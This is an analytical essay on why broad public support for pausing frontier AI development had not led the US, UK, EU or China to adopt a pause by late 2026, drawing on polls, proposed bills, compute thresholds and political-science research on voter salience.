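# Why broad public sympathy for AI pauses has not moved governments

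## The gap between opinion and policy

An AI pause is a halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used an open letter to ask AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, and the demand has since moved from open letters into polls, bills and election campaigns, especially in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based and most of the polling is done.

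In September 2026, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a proposal in Congress to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability across most or all intellectual tasks). According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The question combines two policies, so the result does not show how many people want the pause by itself, but wording alone does not explain a majority that large.

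By early December 2026, no national government was known to have ordered such a pause. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, and the bills behind the poll had not got past committee, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Trump and six technology executives signed an accord on safety audits in September, but it is voluntary, according to an Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI.

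The British government rejected a ban on superintelligence in September, after more than 70 members of Parliament asked for one, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Two months later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but not a pause.

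In the European Union, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used her annual address in September to call for "pacing" the most advanced models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). On 30 November she said that Europe might be behind in building such models and needed to "speed up" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). China's foreign ministry responded to the autumn's calls for a slowdown by warning against fear-mongering (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). China has issued safety guidance but has no comprehensive AI law yet, let alone one that stops anyone from training a model.

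The only enacted prohibition is a city ordinance. In November 2026 the council of Bloomington, Indiana, banned superintelligence within city limits. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, concedes that the city cannot currently enforce it, but he hopes that hundreds of cities will copy it and so force higher levels of government to address the subject (Indiana Public Media, *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026).

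### What a pause would stop

People who say they favour a pause may mean different things by it, and some of the apparent gap between public and government comes from treating these as one position. Most versions concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems covered change from month to month. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), that the current systems increasingly act autonomously, use digital tools, and finish long tasks with little human involvement once these are set. He cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute in which the length of cyber tasks that such models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

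The mildest demand is for a slower pace. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 30 November he proposed a law under which companies would assess risks before training an advanced model, independent testers would examine it, and government could block it if it proved unsafe. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. But he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He wants development to continue with more checks, so citing him in support of a pause misrepresents his position.

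A conditional pause stops the work until a stated condition is met, so its length depends on the condition. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which concerns only superintelligence, would keep a prohibition in force until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely, and strong public support for it. The congressional bill sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop covered development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. A campaign could describe both as pauses "until it is safe". But a determined administration might meet the bill's condition in a couple of years without anyone having shown that any system was safe, while scientific consensus might take decades or never come.

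Other proposals would limit computing power. A compute threshold is an amount of computing used in training, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications), above which a rule applies. For a language model a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or just over 10²⁵ operations. Regulators like the measure because they can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and the days they will run. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before the model exists.

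The same computing threshold can have very different effects in different laws. A strict cap forbids every training run above it. In the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations defines which systems the temporary pause would cover. The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold at 10²⁵, but a company that crosses it may keep training and has duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

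Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate held, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years and fall below the threshold. This is presumably why the House bill has the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year.

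The ban on superintelligence is the only part of the Sanders–Casar bill without an end date. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills with this aim in the United States and Britain. Such a ban could in principle leave every product now on sale alone, but it is hard to tell which systems it would cover. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared Bloomington's ordinance to a law against drugs that are "too strong", with no way to tell which ones those are. To get around this problem, the House bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to destroy or disempower humanity, and also restricts systems that could help create it. This makes the ban harder to evade, but also more likely to cover the work laboratories do now, since the leading companies already use their models to help build the next ones.

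How wide the gap looks depends on which of these demands is compared with policy. Von der Leyen has endorsed a slower pace, though without a law to enforce it, while none of the four governments has moved toward a halt. The public seems to draw a similar distinction, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in a September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

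### How often majorities get their way

Political scientists have spent decades measuring how often majorities get the policies they want, and have found that majorities often do not get them. The absence of an AI pause is therefore less surprising than it may seem, and does not necessarily mean that democracy has broken down.

Studies of public opinion and policy measure both responsiveness and congruence. Responsiveness is how much more likely a policy is to be adopted as support for it grows. Congruence is whether the majority has the policy it prefers. A government can do well on responsiveness and badly on congruence. Suppose a proposal has a 10% chance of adoption when 30% of the public supports it and a 45% chance when 80% does. Public support makes adoption much more likely, but even a proposal with 80% support fails more often than it passes.

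In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, Paul Burstein (2003) coded the findings of 30 published studies on how opinion affects policy. Opinion had a detectable effect in about three-quarters of the estimates. The effect was stronger when salience was high, meaning that people gave the issue more weight relative to others, especially when voting. It mostly remained when researchers took interest groups and parties into account. These findings are at the optimistic end of the literature, and Burstein later argued that such estimates are too high. Pollsters ask about issues that are already prominent, and researchers study the issues pollsters have asked about, so the studies include few of the obscure issues on which governments feel little pressure.

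In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) measured directly how often state policy matches majority opinion. They studied 39 policies on which American states must in effect choose yes or no, in areas such as abortion, education, health care and law enforcement. Few polls are large enough to be reliable for a single state, so they pooled national surveys, modelled how opinion varied with demographic group and place, and weighted the results by the makeup of each state's population. States with more support for a measure were much more likely to have it. Yet policy matched the majority's preference only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce on a yes-or-no choice. Here too, the mismatch was smaller on more salient issues.

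Nobody has put a pause to the states in this way, and the decision is mostly a national one anyway. The closest study of national policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They assembled 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured or opposed a change in federal policy, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. When they combined these in one statistical model, the coefficient for the average citizen fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

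That result became famous as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, and it drew heavy criticism. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method could understate ordinary citizens' influence even when it was substantial. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reexamined the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens has replied that if ordinary people win mainly when richer people happen to agree with them, they are lucky rather than influential. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters for any claim that money is what prevents a pause.

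The same article also shows that federal policy is hard to change, whoever wants the change, and this finding does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. When a narrow majority of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only about 30% of the time. When 80% favoured it, the figure was 43%. The 68% in the Data for Progress poll lies between those two levels, so on the historical record a proposal that popular would more likely fail than pass, even before accounting for AI, lobbyists or China.

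It is also early to conclude that governments have denied the public's wish. Gilens and Page allow four years after a survey question for policy to change, so for a question asked in September 2026, policy has until September 2030. Even if the count starts in April 2023, when YouGov found a majority for a six-month pause, the period has a few months to run. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes its seats in January 2027. It is still unclear what those majorities will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

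Gaps between majority opinion and policy are common, but this one is wide enough to need explaining. None of the demands described above, not even the mild one for a slower pace, had become binding law in the United States, Britain, the European Union or China by early December 2026. Party division, the usual explanation in Washington, does not fit well with a proposal that most Republican voters told Data for Progress they supported. The heads of several companies that would have to slow down have also said publicly that they want to, and it is unusual for a government not to restrain an industry that asks for it.

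No government has paused AI development, even though their political systems differ widely. The American success rates apply only loosely to parliamentary Britain and not at all to China, where no electorate could impose a pause. But if each government had failed to act for local reasons, we would expect some variation, perhaps a short halt or a binding cap in one country. The lack of any such exception suggests that the governments share some reasons for not acting, or that they watch one another.

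### What an explanation has to do

Public sympathy for an AI pause may have failed to move governments for many reasons. Voters may prefer rules to a halt, or may not care enough about AI to punish anyone over it. Industry may be blocking action with money, or may not need to because governments depend on its investment. Leaders may fear China, doubt the danger, or doubt that a pause would help. Perhaps nothing bad enough has happened yet, or the conditions for a new law have not all been present at once. Any of these could explain the lack of a pause, so that fact alone is not enough to tell which are correct.

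Governments have acted on AI. The United States has its accord, the United Kingdom has built a testing institute and taken AI to the G20, the European Union has set obligations for large models, and China has published safety frameworks. These steps are hard to explain if politicians simply ignore public worry about AI. A better explanation would account for why governments took these steps and went no further.

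An explanation should also predict what happens when its supposed cause changes. A leader's disbelief in the danger may matter a great deal in Washington, where Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. But something else must explain why Britain has no pause either, because its leader takes the danger seriously. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point" beyond which it could do significant harm, as Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported.

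Bloomington passed a ban, but a single case reveals little about why other governments have not. The city has no frontier developer to lose, no rival power to race and almost no power of enforcement. Its ban is therefore equally consistent with the obstacle elsewhere being industry money, fear of China, dependence on investment, or the burdens an effective law would impose. Distinguishing among these explanations requires cases in which one supposed cause changes while the others stay the same, such as an election that makes AI matter more to voters, an AI question on which the companies spent heavily and lost, or an earlier technology that the public wanted stopped and that no foreign rival was pursuing.

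## The view that the public wants rules rather than a pause

The simplest explanation for why governments have not paused AI is that most people do not want a pause. On this view, people who tell pollsters they support one mostly want AI brought under control, and they say yes because the pollster offered no other way to do it. When they can choose strict rules instead, most of them do. If so, a government that lets AI development continue is defying the public only if it also refuses to regulate.

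### What the pause polls asked

Support for a pause is highest when pollsters ask whether people support or oppose a single proposal. In the summer of 2025, the survey firm Verasight asked Americans about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% favoured the idea and 16% opposed it. A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey in which just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

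In the same survey, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. Many of these people could accept today's research continuing, so the figure does not measure support for a pause.

Support is lower when respondents have to weigh a pause against the benefits of carrying on. In September 2026 the firm Public First polled six countries for the news organisation Politico. Respondents could choose to pause AI development because AI is already advanced enough and going further would be risky, or to continue it because the benefits would be significant. Support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek version of Politico's report. Most of these results are pluralities, but a Romanian version,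 Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, describes them as a majority.

Other pollsters ask how fast AI is moving. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the wording of five such polls, including ones by YouGov for CBS News, by Quinnipiac University, and by the Associated Press with the research centre NORC.

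| Pollster and sponsor | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, for itself | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | For or against a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until there are stronger regulations | 67% for, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | For or against an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds for |
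| Data for Progress (from Common Dreams) | Published 9 September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | For or against a temporary pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Public First, for Politico (from topontiki.gr) | 13–15 September 2026 | More than 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for significant benefits | 45–51% pause, 30–40% continue |
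| YouGov, for CBS News (from Hendrix) | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University (from Hendrix) | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults | What US companies should do about powerful AI systems; stopping and slowing last "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% move faster |
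| AP-NORC (from Hendrix) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |

The polls that found support of around two-thirds all asked about a pause that leads to something else. Verasight asked about a pause that would last until stronger regulations exist, and the bill that Data for Progress tested would lift its pause once a new regulator had set safety rules. Someone who mainly wants regulation has good reason to say yes to both, so the answers don't show whether people want a pause or rules.

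The AP-NORC question does not mention a policy, so people who say AI is developing too fast may want the government to retrain workers, test models or do nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten people in the same poll said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but that answer does not specify how the government should do it.

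YouGov and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question within about a week of each other, but the share who wanted companies to stop was two and a half times as large in Quinnipiac's poll, and the share content with the current pace was less than half as large. Quinnipiac gave a reason and an end point for stopping and slowing, but not for carrying on. It also asked about "powerful AI systems", whereas YouGov asked about AI research in general. News in the intervening days may explain part of the difference. Even with wording more favourable to stopping, fewer than a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose that option.

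Republicans' answers also depend on the question. Most Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported the pause and ban. But when YouGov offered a range of speeds that same month, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 68% of Democrats. A Republican member of Congress who opposes a pause may therefore be representing Republican voters fairly well.

Some of these sponsors have a stake in the result. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* also encouraged independent researchers to run more such studies. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, published its poll within a week of Senator Sanders announcing the bill, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September. But Verasight paid for its own poll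 and got almost the same result as Data for Progress. The high numbers seem to come more from the kind of question asked than from who paid for the poll.

### What happens when rules are on offer

The best evidence for the view that people want rules comes from a set of forced-choice questions in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). These questions make respondents choose between two policies instead of approving or rejecting one. The institute, a research and polling organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

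The institute described three policies for the most advanced AI. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build in safety and security measures, including protections against AI helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Under a temporary ban, nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. With no regulation, users alone would be responsible for illegal activity. It asked about the policies two at a time, and did something similar for data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

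| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| A local data centre with AI safety rules, or one without | 73% to 6% |
| No local data centre, or one without AI safety rules | 57% to 21% |
| A local data centre with AI safety rules, or none | 47% to 38% |

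The ban has 63% support when the alternative is no regulation and 21% when the alternative is mandatory standards. On these figures, at least 42% of voters would choose the ban over no regulation but not over standards, which is about two-thirds of those who prefer it to no regulation. The institute concludes that these voters are rejecting an unregulated industry more than they are asking for prohibition.

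Opposition to data centres weakens in the same way, but less. Support for an identically worded local ban fell from 57% to 38% once the data centre came with safety rules and worker protections. A ban on something people would have to live near apparently keeps more of its supporters than a ban on a kind of software.

How many people accept a data centre depends on the alternative they are offered. The institute's own summary states that 72% and 76% of voters in the two main parties accept a local data centre that comes with safety rules. Those percentages match the results of a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without the rules. When people could refuse the data centre altogether, fewer than half accepted it.

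The institute is not neutral either. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called the institute's surveys "our polling" and demanded AI legislation. The policy that won in the June survey is close to what such groups want, and it was described attractively. Voters heard that the standards would guard against bioweapons and loss of control. They were not asked to consider what should happen if companies could not meet the standards, which a campaigner for a pause would have included in the question.

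Surveys by other organisations also suggest that the public wants rules rather than a pause, though none offers so direct a choice. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, reports that people in a July poll of 1,000 registered voters for the think tank Third Way worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families and wanted rules to protect them. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* finds that people across nine countries want rules but not bans.

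### Why simple approval questions overstate support

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. It is strongest when people have not thought much about the subject, and many voters may still not have thought much about AI. It came last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

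The Future of Life Institute's survey probably shows a trace of this habit. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group, so at least a few must have supported both.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, can also make a result more convincing when many respondents disagree. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the public wants AI stopped on principle.

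Even a careful respondent can approve policies that a government could not carry out together. Nearly three-quarters of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so at least a third must have supported both. They may have meant a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have liked anything that sounded cautious. The pause had less total support than heavy regulation, rules like those for medicines, or rules like those for software. It did better among people with low incomes and those who had never used AI tools, where it came second.

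The lack of an alternative probably matters more than respondents' habit of agreeing. The AI Policy Institute asked about reviewing AI models before release in both ways. When it asked people whether they supported or opposed a formal review, 65% supported it and 19% opposed it. When it asked them to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter touch, 68% chose the formal review and 20% chose the lighter touch. The results were almost the same, although the questions also differed in other ways. A forced choice reduces support for a policy when respondents prefer the alternative. They preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban, but they did not prefer a lighter touch to formal review.

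### Questions that mention the cost

A pause might delay medical advances, cost investors money or help a rival country, but most questions about whether people approve of a pause leave out these drawbacks. When pollsters do include them, they usually ask about caution in general rather than a pause. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a 2025 Axios and Harris poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower (The Daily Beast, 2025, *Americans want companies to pump the brakes on AI*).

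Rules also keep majority support when the poll question mentions slower progress. According to the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for regulation, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project found that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The same research found 72% in favour of independent safety tests before release.

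So most people still choose caution when a pollster mentions its drawbacks. But these questions make caution easy to choose, because hardly anyone wants companies to get AI wrong, and a careful approach could mean just a few more weeks of testing. Public First's question for Politico weighed an actual halt against the benefits of continuing, and about half of respondents chose the halt, well below the four-fifths who choose care. The questions differ too much for this gap to measure the effect of mentioning drawbacks, but it is what one would expect if people were less willing to accept the drawbacks of a pause than those of rules.

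Experiments give firmer evidence because researchers vary the question at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, in which respondents compare pairs of invented policies. Each policy put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate how much each feature added to a policy's chances of being chosen.

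Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose one of the invented policies, none of which was a pause (roughly 56% against 44%). This effect was about four times that of either of the other features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. The 12-point lead is much smaller than the 60-point lead in the Fox News poll, partly because respondents were also weighing who would regulate and where, as they would with an actual bill.

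Demand for rules also depends on what people expect AI to do. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in eleven countries that presented people with different effects of AI at work. Support for strict regulation was highest when AI destroyed jobs without making firms more profitable, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This pattern held across the political spectrum. If one added fact can shift people's view of workplace rules this much, their view of a pause could presumably shift too.

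The clearest test would ask two random halves of a sample the same question about a pause, but mention China or the medical benefits at stake to only one half. None of the polls or experiments above does this, so it is uncertain how much of the two-thirds support for a pause would survive an opposition campaign.

### What the view cannot explain

The AI Policy Institute's survey also contains the best evidence against this view. It found that 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which amounts to a conditional pause. Some of the 82% will reflect people's tendency to agree when asked an agree-or-disagree question, but only 8% disagreed.

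The 82% and the 21% who preferred a ban to standards need not contradict each other. The ban would apply to anything more powerful than today's systems, while the 82% were considering AI smarter than humans. A voter could sensibly want standards now and a halt later, if companies approach that level without being able to control what they build. Choosing standards could also mean choosing a pause. The institute's standards would require protections against AI escaping human control, and if no company could provide them, a regulator that enforced the requirement would have to stop development.

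A more serious problem for this view is that governments have not adopted the rules either. The United States has a voluntary accord and an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. If politicians were simply following a public that prefers standards to a pause, the country would have mandatory federal standards by now. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred required to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. Party division explains the lack of rules less easily than it might explain the lack of a pause, since 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory testing before release.

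In the forced-choice questions, voters preferred standards to a temporary ban, and a temporary ban to no regulation. If Congress will not pass standards, then, most voters would rather have the ban than nothing, which is an argument for a pause. A legislator who opposes a pause because the public prefers rules has a good argument only while also trying to pass those rules.

The European Union fits the view better. It has binding duties for large models and no pause, as would be expected if the public wanted rules. But if Europeans supported a pause only because they lacked rules, support should be much lower in the Union than in Britain, which has no comparable law. In the Politico poll, support was 45% in Germany and 51% in Britain, with France and Spain in between. The difference is small and may have nothing to do with the law. This is only weak evidence against the view, because many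 Europeans may not know what the AI Act requires and the poll did not offer them rules as an option. Still, the results don't suggest that passing rules ends the demand for a pause.

In the United States, this view helps explain the lack of an immediate halt, because most of the apparent majority for one disappears when surveys offer alternatives. Between 12% and 30% of adults want companies to stop when they can also choose slowing down, and 21% of likely voters prefer a temporary ban to mandatory standards. The view does much less to explain why development has not slowed, since 43% to 47% choose slowing down when stopping is a separate option, and together with those who would stop they form a majority. It cannot explain the lack of binding federal standards, which about two-thirds of voters prefer to a ban and nearly four-fifths prefer to no regulation.

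## The view that voters care too little about AI

A voter can want binding rules for AI, or even a pause, and still choose a candidate who opposes both but promises cheaper petrol. If most voters are like this, a politician loses few votes by ignoring their views on AI. On this view, majorities do want AI slowed or regulated, as polls find, but too few people choose candidates on that basis.

Suppose a senator votes against a pause. The effect on the senator's support is roughly

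net loss = (F × f) − (O × o)

where F and O are the shares of voters who favour and oppose the pause, and f and o are the shares of each group who would change their vote over it. Data for Progress found 68% in favour and 25% against. If 1% of supporters and 3% of opponents would switch, the senator loses 0.68 points and gains 0.75, and so does slightly better by defying the majority. These switching rates are invented, but they show why a politician needs to know more than how many people favour a pause.

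In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually gets its way when voters are not paying attention. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in several rich countries, which matter a great deal to company managers but hardly at all to voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Politicians deferred to their expertise, journalists had little reason to cover a dull subject, and business representatives sat on the committees that drafted many of the rules. Executive pay, by contrast, angered the public, so politicians had a reason to take on the managers, and expertise counted for less.

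AI policy seems to fit this theory well, since few people outside the companies know how to write a rule about training runs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the technology lobby and a sympathetic administration will settle AI policy in the United States as long as the public pays little attention. If this is right, politicians should start to act once voters care more.

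### Measuring how much voters care

The share of Americans who treated AI as an important issue in 2026 ranged from almost none to nearly half, depending on the question. Gallup (2026) asks people every month to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting answers. Other pollsters supply a list. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports ratings of 13 national problems, and its *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports ratings of 16 voting issues. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* describes an AP-NORC poll on priorities for the next Congress. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, says that voters in an NBC News exit poll had to pick a single issue.

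| Source | Date | Question | Result for AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Monthly, January–July 2026 | Name the most important problem facing the country | Under 0.5% for all computers and technology, except 1% in April | Government or poor leadership, 28% (July) |
| Pew Research Center | 20–26 April 2026 | How big a problem is each of these 13? | Not on the list | Money in politics, 74% "very big" |
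| Pew Research Center | Published 8 October 2026 | How important is each of these 16 issues to your vote? | 44% "very important", 11th place | The economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC (from National Herald) | Published before the 3 November election | Which of these should be high priorities for Congress? | About 40% for new AI laws | Lower living costs, about 80% |
| NBC News exit poll (from Adevărul) | November 2026 | Which of these six issues matters most? | Not on the list | The economy, 39% |

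People answer an open question with what is already on their minds. Gallup's respondents could name more than one problem (July's answers add up to 133%), yet hardly anyone mentioned technology. Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under unemployment, but that category never rose above 3% in those seven months.

People choosing from a poll's list are reminded of issues they would not have thought of, but they cannot choose any the pollster left out. AI was missing from Pew's April list and from the exit poll's six options, so neither result is evidence that the public ranks it low. The omissions suggest only that pollsters did not yet consider AI a main issue.

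When people rate each issue separately, they can call as many important as they like. The percentages in Pew's October survey add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. Someone with one vote and two main candidates cannot act on eight priorities, so the 44% figure for AI greatly overstates how many votes the issue could move.

AI's position on that list is more informative. AI ranked just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%), which American politicians rarely ignore. But abortion and guns each have organised groups of voters who will reject a candidate over that single issue, and a rating does not show whether AI has such voters.

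AI also had to compete with other issues for voters' attention in 2026. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war led voters' priorities. In early October, inflation was the top issue for Americans, and the share who called it their most important issue reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). People can become more worried about AI without ranking it higher if they have also become more worried about food prices.

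AI also has low salience outside the United States. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

Voters' lack of interest may partly reflect politicians' silence. Parties prefer to campaign on issues where voters trust them more than the other side, and neither had that advantage on AI. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% thought Democrats would, and a third chose neither. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* put Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. If candidates don't disagree about AI in public, voters who care about it can't use it to choose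 between them.

### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether some descriptions of AI risk could make people care more. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). They wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

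The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked for the most and least compelling. People saw each message about three times on average. The method avoids the problem with Pew's ratings, because nobody can call every message important.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children were also near the top. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so the subject seemed to matter more than the wording.

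These scores are relative. A message about jobs scores higher than one about extinction, but it may still not persuade anyone to write to Congress. In the team's focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages. A single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, so better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher.

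Online search patterns fit the survey. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides after conversations with chatbots.

The case for pausing frontier development rests largely on the danger of losing control of AI, which is the kind of warning that moved people least. Warnings about jobs and children moved them more, but people with those worries don't necessarily want to halt the training of new models. A parent worried about chatbots may want age limits, and a worker worried about redundancy may want retraining or unemployment pay.

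### The November exit polls

The best evidence that voters had begun to care came from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. According to a widely repeated figure from an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. The figure appears in that form in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, which cites the news service Stateline, and in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

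Other reports describe the subject of the question differently. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, splits the 56% into 23% who called data centres crucial and 33% who called them a major factor, and does not mention AI as part of the question. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says over half of voters called "AI data centers" a major factor. Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026), an Associated Press report, says about a quarter of voters called AI itself crucial.

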